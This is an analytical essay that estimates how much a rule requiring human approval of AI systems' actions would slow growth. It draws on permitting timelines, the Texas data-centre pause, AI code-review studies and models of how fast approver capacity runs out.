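Suppose a power station planned by an AI system needs a two-year environmental review and a two-year check of the plan, and both happen at the same time. Dropping only one would save no time, but dropping both would let the station open two years sooner. A supporter of the check could say that it adds no delay because the environmental review takes two years anyway, but an opponent could make the same argument about the environmental review.

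Regulatory clearance is a form of human approval, so a defender of the approval rule who counts it as a separate limit is relying on slow human decisions to show that requiring human approval adds little delay. Leaving clearance out avoids the circularity, but then experiments, construction, equipment and energy must slow the economy enough by themselves for the argument to hold.

The best reply is that environmental law would be the same with or without the new rule, so a government deciding whether to adopt the rule should count only what it adds. The rule may add no time, because people can examine an AI system's plan while an agency studies its effects on a nearby river.

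The reply is sound for one new rule, but it compares that rule with an economy in which AI does all the work and officials still issue permits as they do now. The original comparison was with full automation, under which no work waits for a person's permission, including an official's permit.

The table shows the difference for a plant that takes 104 weeks to build. An expert review of the AI system's plan takes twelve weeks and runs alongside clearance. Construction starts when both have finished.

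| Clearance | Total without the AI review | Total with it | Added by the AI review | Added by clearance and AI review together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 weeks | 208 weeks | 208 weeks | 0% | 100% |
| 26 weeks | 130 weeks | 130 weeks | 0% | 25% |
| 4 weeks | 108 weeks | 116 weeks | 7% | 12% |
| None | 104 weeks | 116 weeks | 12% | 12% |

If clearance takes two years, the AI review adds no time, but human permission as a whole still doubles the time. The reply also fails if clearance becomes fast. A government willing to let AI systems build factories without asking anyone would probably not keep a two-year permit process for them.

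### How much of clearance is deciding

Regulatory clearance would still take some time even if no person had to decide anything, because the evidence it requires can take a season of wildlife surveys or years of drug trials to gather. The case for keeping clearance on the list of physical limits depends on how much of the total time is spent gathering evidence.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of projects they permit or fund. The most thorough review produces an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the first public notice to the final version, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies then typically took another 2.8 months to issue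 a decision, so roughly a tenth of the process came after the analysis was complete.

Agencies can't have spent all of the other nine tenths on examination, because projects change, applicants run short of money, and agencies put work aside. The council did not subtract these delays because agencies have not consistently recorded when they stopped work. Times also vary widely. Of 1,903 statements, agencies finished 118 within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

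Most projects never need such a statement. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) found that 91 percent of about 32,000 federal reviews of energy projects were "categorical exclusions", short reviews that take days or weeks. Around 95 percent of American solar capacity is on private land, where federal review usually doesn't apply. But the projects that do need a statement tend to be large, and an automated economy would presumably build many large projects. Zapatka and Landau also say that poor data have kept researchers from working out which steps of a review cause the delay.

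The threat of lawsuits adds time to permitting even when nobody sues. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* notes that some early environmental impact statements were under ten pages long, while a government report from the first Trump administration put the median final statement at 447 pages. The centre describes the risk of litigation as a key reason for the growth. Faster reviews may also lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. This is a correlation, and the Forest Service may simply handle more contested projects.

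Grid connections take longer still. In *Queued Up*, a report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found that a typical American power plant that opened in 2024 had applied to join the grid 55 months earlier, compared with 22 months for one that opened in 2008. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that supplies data to the laboratory, reports a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. These figures cover power plants, not data centres, which apply to draw power from the grid.

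Before a power plant can connect to the grid, engineers study whether the wires can carry its power and what upgrades they need. The developer and the grid operator then sign an agreement. Among plants that opened in 2024 and had usable records, the median time from agreement to operation was 35 months, so much of the wait came after permission to connect. In California, where this stage has been especially long, Rand and colleagues attribute the delay largely to the need to find buyers for the power, get other permits and wait for transmission lines to be finished.

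Projects spend a lot of the time before the agreement waiting in a queue. PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and planned to resume in 2026. Developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests they made between 2000 and 2019. When one project drops out late, the operator may have to repeat its studies of the others.

Connection times also depend on how the grid operator runs the process. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months for similar requests in a wider American sample. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports that Texas is faster partly because federal connection procedures don't apply there. If so, rules account for some of the difference. But no procedure can make an overloaded line carry more power, so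 part of the wait is due to physical limits.

Drug review is easier to separate into stages, because most of the evidence comes from trials that finish before the company applies. Under its current performance goals, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide most applications for entirely new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Both periods start after a two-month check that the application is ready for review. Priority drugs need the same kind of evidence as standard ones, so the extra four months for standard drugs probably reflect staffing and scheduling more than the time required for careful review.

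FDA reviews averaged 1.3 years between 2011 and 2020, longer than the target. Some of the excess probably comes from applications that the agency sent back for more data.

| Clearance | Typical total | What the figures separate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | 26 months, then a decision | 2.8 months from final statement to decision | Evidence, redesign, drafting and pauses |
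| Grid connection for a power plant | 55 months | 35 months from agreement to operation | Queueing, studies and repeated studies |
| New drug application | 12 months, or 8 with priority | 2 months for the readiness check | Queueing and examination |

Even the trials aren't a purely physical wait, since their length depends partly on how much proof the FDA demands.

### Building chip plants in different countries

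If permits explained most of the time it takes to build a factory, countries with different rules should have very different building times. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares building times for chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States.

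An American plant built at the Japanese pace would have opened 152 days earlier, taking about a fifth less time. The gap has probably widened, because the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. But even the fastest country took more than a year and a half, which supports the claim that construction is slow for reasons other than permits.

These averages are not strong evidence of how much permits slow construction. They count from the start of construction, so they miss any time spent obtaining permits beforehand. Japan and Taiwan also require permits, so none of the averages shows how fast a company could build without them. The differences may also reflect plant size and the experience of local contractors.

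### The Texas pause

Texas, where OpenAI built its Abilene data centre in 16 months, chose in 2026 to stop data centre projects by withholding regulatory clearance. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported that on 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to audit every data centre that wanted to join the state's main grid, and that approvals stopped until the audit was complete. ERCOT, the grid operator, faced connection requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. It delayed a planned review of large connections.

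In practice, the order covered only some data centres. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts. Smaller data centres could go ahead, as could those that built their own power plants and stayed off the grid. Parts of Texas, including El Paso and the Panhandle, are outside ERCOT's grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays.

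Abbott closed some of these gaps in September. On the 14th he ordered an audit of data centres' water use. A week later he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centre projects, and said every other state agency would pause approvals too. A developer with its own power plant may need an air permit, so it could no longer count on avoiding the pause by staying off the grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers more than 400 data centres and that ERCOT expected to finish in December. The environmental agency had until 19 October to report how it was complying.

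An audit that ends in December would mean a pause of about four months. Losing that much work would lengthen a 16-month project like Abilene by a quarter. A developer already facing a three-year wait for a turbine might lose no time. But The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the halt has no fixed end date, so builders can't easily plan other work around it. The calculations in favour of approval assume that people answer within a known time.

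The pause was partly a human limit and partly a physical one. It delayed some projects that the grid could have served, but for others it only formalized a shortage that already existed. Abbott could have let approvals continue during the audit, so the pause was not caused by a shortage of reviewers. But he acted out of concern for the grid, the water supply and household bills, and both grid capacity and water are physically scarce. The 474 gigawatts of requests are about 28 times the combined capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the International Energy Agency tracks. An AI system in charge of the Texas grid would also have had to refuse or postpone most of those requests.

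### Growth with regulatory time removed

Damon Binder's later estimates exclude regulatory clearance, so they show how much physical limits alone can constrain growth. His fast case assumes no regulatory or administrative time and the shortest construction times on record, but concrete still has to harden and chips still take weeks to process.

With these waits and otherwise unchanged production methods, the economy grows at about 0.68 a year at wartime hours, compared with 0.79 with no waits. In the one-industry equation for delay, $g = ae^{-gL}$, the lower rate corresponds to an average wait of 2.6 months before new capital enters use.

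Binder assumes that AI would speed up many industrial steps about threefold. If today's average wait were three times as long as in the fast case, or nearly eight months, the same equation would give a growth rate of 0.55. The economy would double in 15 months instead of 12, and after ten years it would be less than a third as large as in the fast case. This is only a rough reconstruction of the difference between present and fast conditions, and regulation accounts for only part of that difference, because the fast case also includes much faster construction.

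Adding back regulatory time alone gives a cleaner estimate. If clearance left all new capital idle for six months, growth would fall from 0.68 to 0.54. A full year's delay would reduce it to 0.45.

However, an environmental review leaves very little capital idle if it ends before anyone orders steel. Waiting for a grid connection can leave much more idle, because a finished power plant that isn't connected ties up all the capital invested in it.

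These numbers weaken the argument that other limits slow growth before human approval does, if regulatory clearance isn't counted among those limits. Physical limits alone would still let the economy double in about a year, which is fast enough for short approval delays to matter.

### Regulation as the main obstacle

In *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argues that regulation and other social obstacles hold back large industries such as housing, energy, transport and health care more than a lack of technology does. He would therefore rank regulatory clearance among the main limits on AI-driven growth. An AI system might design a cheaper apartment block, but the design adds no homes if the city won't allow anyone to build it. If such obstacles remain, AI could change daily life a great deal, as the internet did, and still do little for productivity.

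The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues from growth theory that adding more machines or AI workers brings diminishing returns, so technology and institutions decide how rich people become in the long run. Migrants from poor countries to the United States quickly close 40 percent or more of the gap between their wages and those of Americans. They bring the same skills they had at home, so the gain must come largely from the place they move to. According to the essay, AI will probably speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but growth probably could not stay at 30 percent a year.

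If a city forbids an apartment block, it makes no difference how long somebody spends checking the AI system's design. But in Dourado's account, people's refusals already keep output far below what it would be under looser rules. Someone who accepts that account can say that one more approval would reduce output only slightly while the present rules last, but they can't also say that human approval in general has little effect on output.

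His argument also assumes that regulation will stay roughly the same, which recent American policy gives some reason to doubt. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that the Interior Department plans to complete impact statements within a month, and that in May it signed off on a less thorough environmental assessment after 14 days. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) claims that emergency procedures can permit energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. These are a government's plans and claims about its own work, and short reviews may miss real harm. Still, they suggest that much of the usual two years is due to policy, which a government can change far more easily than physical limits such as the time concrete takes to harden.

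Congress also lets applicants pay 125 percent of the cost of preparing an environmental impact statement in return for a one-year deadline, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The firm also says that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *Seven County*, requires courts to defer more to agencies. If the ruling makes agencies less afraid of losing in court, they may write shorter statements.

### Faster review with people still deciding

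AI could speed up regulatory clearance while officials still make the decision. It could draft an impact statement, find earlier surveys of the same area or check an application for gaps before an official reviews it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's PermitAI project has assembled more than 120,000 documents from about 60,000 environmental reviews in a form that software can search.

If AI cut the time for a typical impact statement from 26 months to one and people still took 2.8 months to decide, the total would fall from 28.8 months to 3.8. The decision would then take up 74 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, another example of Amdahl's law. This estimate is optimistic because surveys of nesting birds would still have to wait for the nesting season, and cheaper applications might lead to many more being filed.

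Agencies can also decide more at once through tiered review under NEPA, in which an agency first studies a whole programme or region and then relies on that work when it reviews each site. Zapatka and Landau found that the site reviews took less time than ordinary ones, though their comparison left out the time spent on the first study. Only 12 percent of the fuller reviews of low-carbon energy projects were programme-wide or tiered, so agencies could probably use the method more. An approval rule for AI could do the same for factories that share a design, as the repeated buildings at Abilene do.

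A more radical option is to let projects continue during legal challenges. The Institute for Progress discusses a proposal under which a court that found an environmental review faulty could only order the agency to correct it within 180 days, while construction continued. Critics replied that courts would lose any means of holding agencies to account, even in extreme cases. An approval rule for AI that allowed action before review would have the same weakness, because it would remove the delay by giving up the power to stop a bad project before it starts.

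Faster clearance would also make an AI review more likely to delay construction. A twelve-week review can fit within a clearance process of more than two years without extending it, but it would take up nearly three quarters of a 3.8-month process, and any slip could make it the last thing the builders are waiting for. A government could avoid a second wait by having the same officials handle both the clearance and the AI review. They would already have the plans, and checking the AI system's work might add days rather than months to their decision, if they knew enough about AI systems to do it properly.

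## Software, design and other work with few physical limits

Software developers don't have to wait for concrete to harden or patients to recover. An MIT economist told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. If an AI agent writes a change to a program in ten minutes and a person needs an hour to check it, approval takes 86 percent of the total time. If the agent kept working instead of waiting, it would produce 144 changes a day, and checking them would take about 25 full-time reviewers. Ginkgo's whole robotic laboratory would have needed four or five reviewers, even at its fastest possible pace.

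Computing power limits how much AI can write, design or analyse, but that limit is probably far above what people can examine. The argument's second premise, that physical limits hold activity below what approvers can handle, is therefore weakest in digital work.

### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu give each task $i$ two costs, one for an AI agent to do it and one for a person to check the result:

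$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}.$$

Tasks are ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and $K$ is computing power. The cost of checking depends on an expert's wage, $w$, and on $t(i)$, the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, which might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. It also depends on the expert's experience, $S$, which helps them judge the work sooner.

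A firm automates a task if the cost of doing so, $c_A$, is below the wage, and can afford to check the result if the cost of checking, $c_H$, is below a budget $B$. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose computing is so cheap that every task meets the first. Suppose also that an expert costs \$100 an hour, the budget is \$500 a task, experts' experience $S$ is one, and the time needed to find out whether the work is right is spread evenly between zero and ten hours. People can afford to check half the tasks. More computing power doesn't change this share, but halving $S$ would reduce it to a quarter.

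Catalini, Hui and Wu expect people to become less experienced as AI takes over junior work. People gain experience by doing the work or practising in simulations, and lose it over time, so fewer will learn enough to become senior reviewers. As computing power grows, agents take on more tasks, but people can check fewer of them. Only checked work counts as useful labour in the model, so they conclude that human checking limits growth.

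Checking capacity affects whether the gap widens, but not whether the cost of automation falls. Simulated practice, better monitoring tools and faster feedback would narrow the gap if they improved checking quickly enough, and the paper recommends investing in all three. It warns against having AI check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots.

The paper's equations don't support its claim that output is "strictly capped", even if checking capacity doesn't grow. If the verifiable share stays at half, an increase from 1,000 agents to 10,000 raises the number of usefully employed agents from 500 to 5,000 without any more reviewers. The share would have to fall to 5 percent to cancel the gain. The model's fixed amount of human time for steering and checking causes diminishing returns rather than a ceiling. Output would be strictly capped if every piece of work used some of a reviewer's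 time, as the 50 approvals per factory did in the earlier example. That seems a more realistic description of checking, so the paper's conclusion may be right even though its equations don't establish it.

The model also includes agents with broad autonomy, which act whether or not anyone can check them. It counts their unchecked work as worthless, even when correct, and as using up capital. Under these assumptions, a rule against such work would lower measured output but raise useful output. Tools that wait for approval don't produce this waste, but good work goes undone when nobody has time to approve it.

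### Human effort and the size of a task

In Liang's novelty model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. That effort consists of explaining what is wanted, checking the result, correcting mistakes and splitting the work into pieces. Liang lists the model's assumptions and what would happen if they failed.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
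| Decisions are separate | One instruction settles many later decisions | Grows somewhat more slowly than the task |
| A decision is either routine or new | AI often guesses new decisions correctly | Less per decision, but still proportional |
| People check by inspecting the work | Tests or proofs check it automatically | Checking may stop growing with the task |
| People know what they want | They find out only when they see results | At least proportional |
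| AI doesn't learn during the task | It learns from each correction | Explaining grows far more slowly than the task |

Automatic checks matter most for software, because a program either passes a test or doesn't. People still have to decide what the program should do, and a test can miss whatever its writer forgot to include.

Reliability also affects how often people need to check AI's work. If AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Liang assumes that a person checks the work before the chance of having made no errors since the last check falls below 80 percent, which happens after about 22 steps. A project of 5,000 steps then needs about 227 checks. At 99.9 percent reliability it needs about 22. The number of checks still grows with the size of the project, but if AI did ten times as much work and made a tenth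 as many errors per step, people would have no more checking to do than before. Greater reliability wouldn't automatically reduce the number of decisions under an approval rule, because the rule requires one for every consequential action.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

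By the end, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after adoption with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They mainly estimate that AI use at the level reached by April 2026 multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

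The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. After the first human review, changes marked as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to merge than comparable unmarked changes by the same developer.

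The table shows how many pull requests the amount of human review the company managed in April 2026 would have covered under different approval rules. This gives a rough idea of how much a stricter rule might have reduced output.

| Rule | Pull requests for every 100 in early 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | 310 | |
| A person reviews 89%, as before | 237 | 24% |
| A person reviews every one | 211 | 32% |
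| A person comments on 39%, as before | 167 | 46% |

The true shortfalls would probably have been smaller, because reviewers at this company are also developers and could have spent some of the time AI saved them on reviewing. The company could also have hired more people. On the other hand, half of all pull requests received only a silent approval, which may mean that nobody read the change carefully.

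Approval capacity was clearly a limit, since the company kept up its pace by bypassing human reviewers. Doing so had no obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of code changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss problems that take longer to appear. They also found that AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in newer code but only 12 percent in code from before 2022, and that 12 percent gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Review can't easily explain the difference, but old code may be harder to change without breaking something.

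Light review is common elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 AI-written pull requests in popular open projects, although somebody may have read them without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. A rule that counted every change as consequential would require much more reviewing in those projects.

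### From writing code to releasing software

A merged change is still some way from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

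| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. The three economists attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and that human work.

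In a simplified version of the model with one stage and equal weights, 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort raises output by 24 percent. At that point, human effort limits output far more than code does: doubling the code again would add only 1.3 percent, while 10 percent more human effort would add 9.5 percent.

But approval is only part of that human effort. People also test the software, make it work with other systems and decide what to include. Under full automation, AI would do all of this other work, and only approval would still need people. The gap between commits and releases therefore can't show how much an approval rule would slow development. The number of releases may also understate the gain, because developers can put more changes into each one.

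Weak demand could also limit growth. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of the apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If nobody wants another app, approving it faster adds no value, even when the approvers are overworked. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where demand may be stronger.

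### AI research

Research on AI itself needs scarce chips, so it is more physically limited than ordinary software work, but many of its steps are short. A laboratory with enough chips to run 100 experiments at once might need a person to spend 15 minutes approving each one. Three reviewers could keep up if each experiment lasted a day, but the laboratory would need 75 on duty each day if each lasted an hour. A large AI company could afford that many, and the chips would stay busy as long as other approved experiments were ready to run. A series of experiments that depend on one another would still have to wait for each approval.

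Delays here could matter more than in other software because AI research improves the tools that do the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how little computing power they need to reach a given level of capability, and let $C$ be capability itself. Progress accelerates if

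$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1 percent, and $\dot A$ is the speed at which methods improve. The first term measures how past discoveries affect later ones. It is usually well below one, because the easy discoveries are made first. The product measures the feedback in which better methods make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better methods faster.

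Cunningham and colleagues estimate from current data that AI progress would accelerate on its own only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent. They think it is rising, so progress isn't yet accelerating on its own but might soon.

Human approval would weaken the feedback, by Amdahl's law, because faster AI doesn't shorten the wait for approval. In a project with nine days of AI work and one day of waiting for approval, AI that works 15 percent faster speeds up the whole project by only 13 percent. Once the AI work takes one day, the same improvement speeds up the project by only 7 percent. An approval rule could therefore keep AI research from crossing the 15 percent threshold. The lost output might then be very large, although many supporters of tool AI would see preventing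 that acceleration as a reason for the rule.

The loss would be smaller if computing power already limited research. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, along with data and human labour. They add that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Liang argues that important new ideas must come one after another, so adding more agents helps little. But he grants that an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of this thinking into a few days. A twelve-week expert review would then take far longer than the thinking.

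Delay is a measurable disadvantage even without self-sustaining acceleration. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At this pace, a laboratory whose methods were a month out of date would need about 8 percent more computing power to get the same result.

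Some AI developers already work with little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests written without AI, and typically a somewhat lower share of those written with it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term, presumably for developers who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Part of the fall came from changes in which projects were active, since the rate was 40 percent among projects active throughout.

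### When designs still have to be built

Slow approval of digital work reduces total output by a smaller percentage than it reduces digital output, because people also need food, housing and machines. Suppose digital work makes up a tenth of the value of output under full automation. The table shows how much total output falls when an approval rule cuts digital work but leaves physical production unchanged.

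| Fall in digital work | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| One half | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| Nine tenths | 21% | 47% | 79% |

Losing a third of digital work, similar to the software company's shortfall if people had reviewed every change, would barely reduce total output. Losing nine tenths could be disastrous, and it is possible if AI can produce ten times as much as people can check. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output would then fall by 47 percent. It would fall by only 8 percent if digital work had already become so plentiful that it made up just 1 percent of the value of output, much as computing's share of American income fell when computers became cheap.

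The table leaves out the effect of digital work on physical production. If people review factory designs before anyone orders materials, no steel sits idle during the review, but the builders have to use older designs. If designs improve by 20 percent a year, a twelve-week review makes each new factory about 4 percent less productive than one built from the latest design. In the one-industry growth equation, a lasting 4 percent loss of productivity leaves output about 17 percent lower after ten years. If designs improved by only 2 percent a year, the same review would reduce a new factory's productivity by less than half a percent.

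## How long approval would keep its slack

The argument's fourth premise is that approvers will have time to spare for as long as the policy lasts. If output keeps doubling and the number of approvers doesn't, even a large surplus of approvers will eventually run out. How soon depends on how fast decisions multiply and how large the surplus is at the start. The size of the surplus depends on what the rule counts as a decision.

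### One factory at four levels of approval

A rule could require a person's approval for every investment, every main step of a project, every design change or every machine action. The table applies each version of the rule to the same factory, which takes 1,000 robots a year to build, with each robot starting a new action every ten seconds. The industry builds 200 such factories a year and has 1,000 qualified approvers, who each work 2,000 hours a year. These numbers are illustrative.

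| What needs approval | Decisions per factory | Time for each | Approvers' work per factory | Capacity divided by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1 | 200 hours | 200 hours | 50 |
| Project steps | 50 | 10 hours | 500 hours | 20 |
| Design changes | 20,000 | 15 minutes | 5,000 hours | 2 |
| Machine actions | 3 billion | 5 seconds | 4.4 million hours | 0.002 |

The factory's output is the same in every row, but the approvers' work varies by a factor of more than 20,000. If every machine action needed approval, the 200 factories would need about 440,000 approvers, or more than two for every robot. Few people would propose that, but a strict reading of "consequential" might well include design changes, and in that case the approvers would have only twice the capacity they need.

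Requiring approval only for large decisions leaves more decisions to the AI system. Someone who approves the investment in a factory decides whether it gets built, but not how its pressure valves work. For approval to take little effort and still keep people in control, the same set of decisions has to be small and include the important ones.

### The crossing time

Let $s$ be approval capacity divided by present need, $g_D$ the growth rate of decisions and $g_H$ the growth rate of approval capacity, with both rates compounding continuously. The need for approval grows in proportion to $e^{g_D t}$, and capacity in proportion to $s\,e^{g_H t}$. The two are equal after

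$$t = \frac{\ln s}{g_D - g_H}$$

years. Approval has slack until then and binds afterwards. If capacity grows at least as fast as decisions, the slack never runs out.

The table shows the crossing time in years when capacity is fixed and decisions grow as fast as output. The last two columns use Binder's wartime growth rates, with and without consumption.

| Capacity divided by need | 3% growth | 10% | 32% | 59% |
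|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| 200 | 177 | 53 | 17 | 9 |

With ten times as many approvers, the slack would last 77 years longer if the economy grew by 3 percent a year, but less than four years longer at 59 percent. Steady growth in the number of approvers also helps mainly when the economy grows slowly. If their number grew by 5 percent a year, twenty-fold slack would last 60 years instead of 30 at 10 percent economic growth, but only about six months longer at 59 percent.

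Binder makes a similar point about human labour in general. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twenty-fold before it needs more workers, because workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. At 59 percent growth, that takes five years. Starting from today's economy, it would take about nine, because he expects the first two doublings to take roughly six years.

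Binder thinks people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. An approval rule would forbid automating approval. His calculation also assumes that displaced workers can do whatever work remains, but a former driver would need years of training to assess a chemical plant. If only a tenth of displaced workers could learn the remaining work, $s$ would be 2 instead of 20, and the slack would last 14 months.

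### Fewer decisions or quicker ones

One approval could cover a batch of similar projects. If it covered ten factories with the same design, $s$ would rise tenfold, and at 59 percent growth the slack would last about four years longer. Batching helps much more if the batches keep growing. If the number of factories per approval grew by 50 percent a year, the number of decisions would grow by only 9 percent a year, and twenty-fold slack would last 33 years.

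This is more plausible than it may sound. Binder's growth rates assume fixed technology, so most new factories could be copies of old ones. It would be much harder in an economy that grew by inventing new kinds of factory.

A batch can also consist of consecutive steps in one project. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and let AI carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A person who approves the result at the end makes one decision, however long the chain is. A rule requiring approval after every step would break up the chain.

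Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to exempt those that carry little risk. Suppose the rule for project steps exempts the safest 95 percent. Approvers then have twenty times as much spare capacity, but 9,500 decisions a year go ahead without approval. If one in 10,000 of these leads to a serious accident, the industry has about one such accident a year at first, and 19 once output has grown twentyfold. To keep accidents from rising, the government would have to narrow the exemption as the economy grew, which would send decisions back to the approvers.

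AI-written summaries shorten each decision instead. If a summary cuts a ten-hour review to one hour, capacity rises tenfold, and if summaries keep improving, $g_H$ rises too. But the approver then relies on an AI system's account of a proposal that the same system, or a similar one, wrote.

Spare capacity is real only if people examine what they approve. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that when decisions exceed capacity by a large enough margin, reviewers have too little time to understand each one. They then sign because the automated checks have passed, and the records look the same as before. More automated checks can make this worse, because busy reviewers read the test results instead of the work and gradually lose the habit of inspecting it.

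This argument is conceptual and has no data, and its claim that the shift is sudden is open to doubt. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed about two thirds of a much larger number of changes, which looks more like a gradual decline. The quality of the remaining reviews may have fallen faster, since many were just approvals without comment.

After the crossing time, output can therefore grow only as fast as approval capacity if people insist on examining every decision. If they sign without looking, output keeps growing and the rule does not appear to limit growth, because people are no longer checking the decisions they approve.

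Romanchuk and Bondar think organisations must either limit the number of decisions, make somebody responsible for whole batches or systems, or openly let the AI system decide. They compare the problem to high-speed stock trading, where regulators responded to failures with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, rather than by requiring a person to approve each trade.

### Jones and Tonetti's case for slow growth

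If the economy grew slowly for other reasons, approval could keep its slack for generations. Jones and Tonetti argue in detail for slow growth. In their weak-link model, a worker or a machine can do each essential task. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply, and machines then improve at it much faster than people would have.

They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs since 1950. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Better machines for the old tasks would have added little, because people, who improve slowly, would still have been doing all the other tasks.

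These estimates rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list essential tasks and judge when firms had automated them. They call this a "heroic measurement". The automated share in its answers rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

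To simulate the future, they add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so raise output again. The stock of ideas, $Q$, grows according to

$$\dot Q = \bar q\, R^{\lambda} Q^{\phi},$$

where $R$ is research spending and $\bar q$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\phi$ to −2, so once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same spending adds only a quarter as many new ideas.

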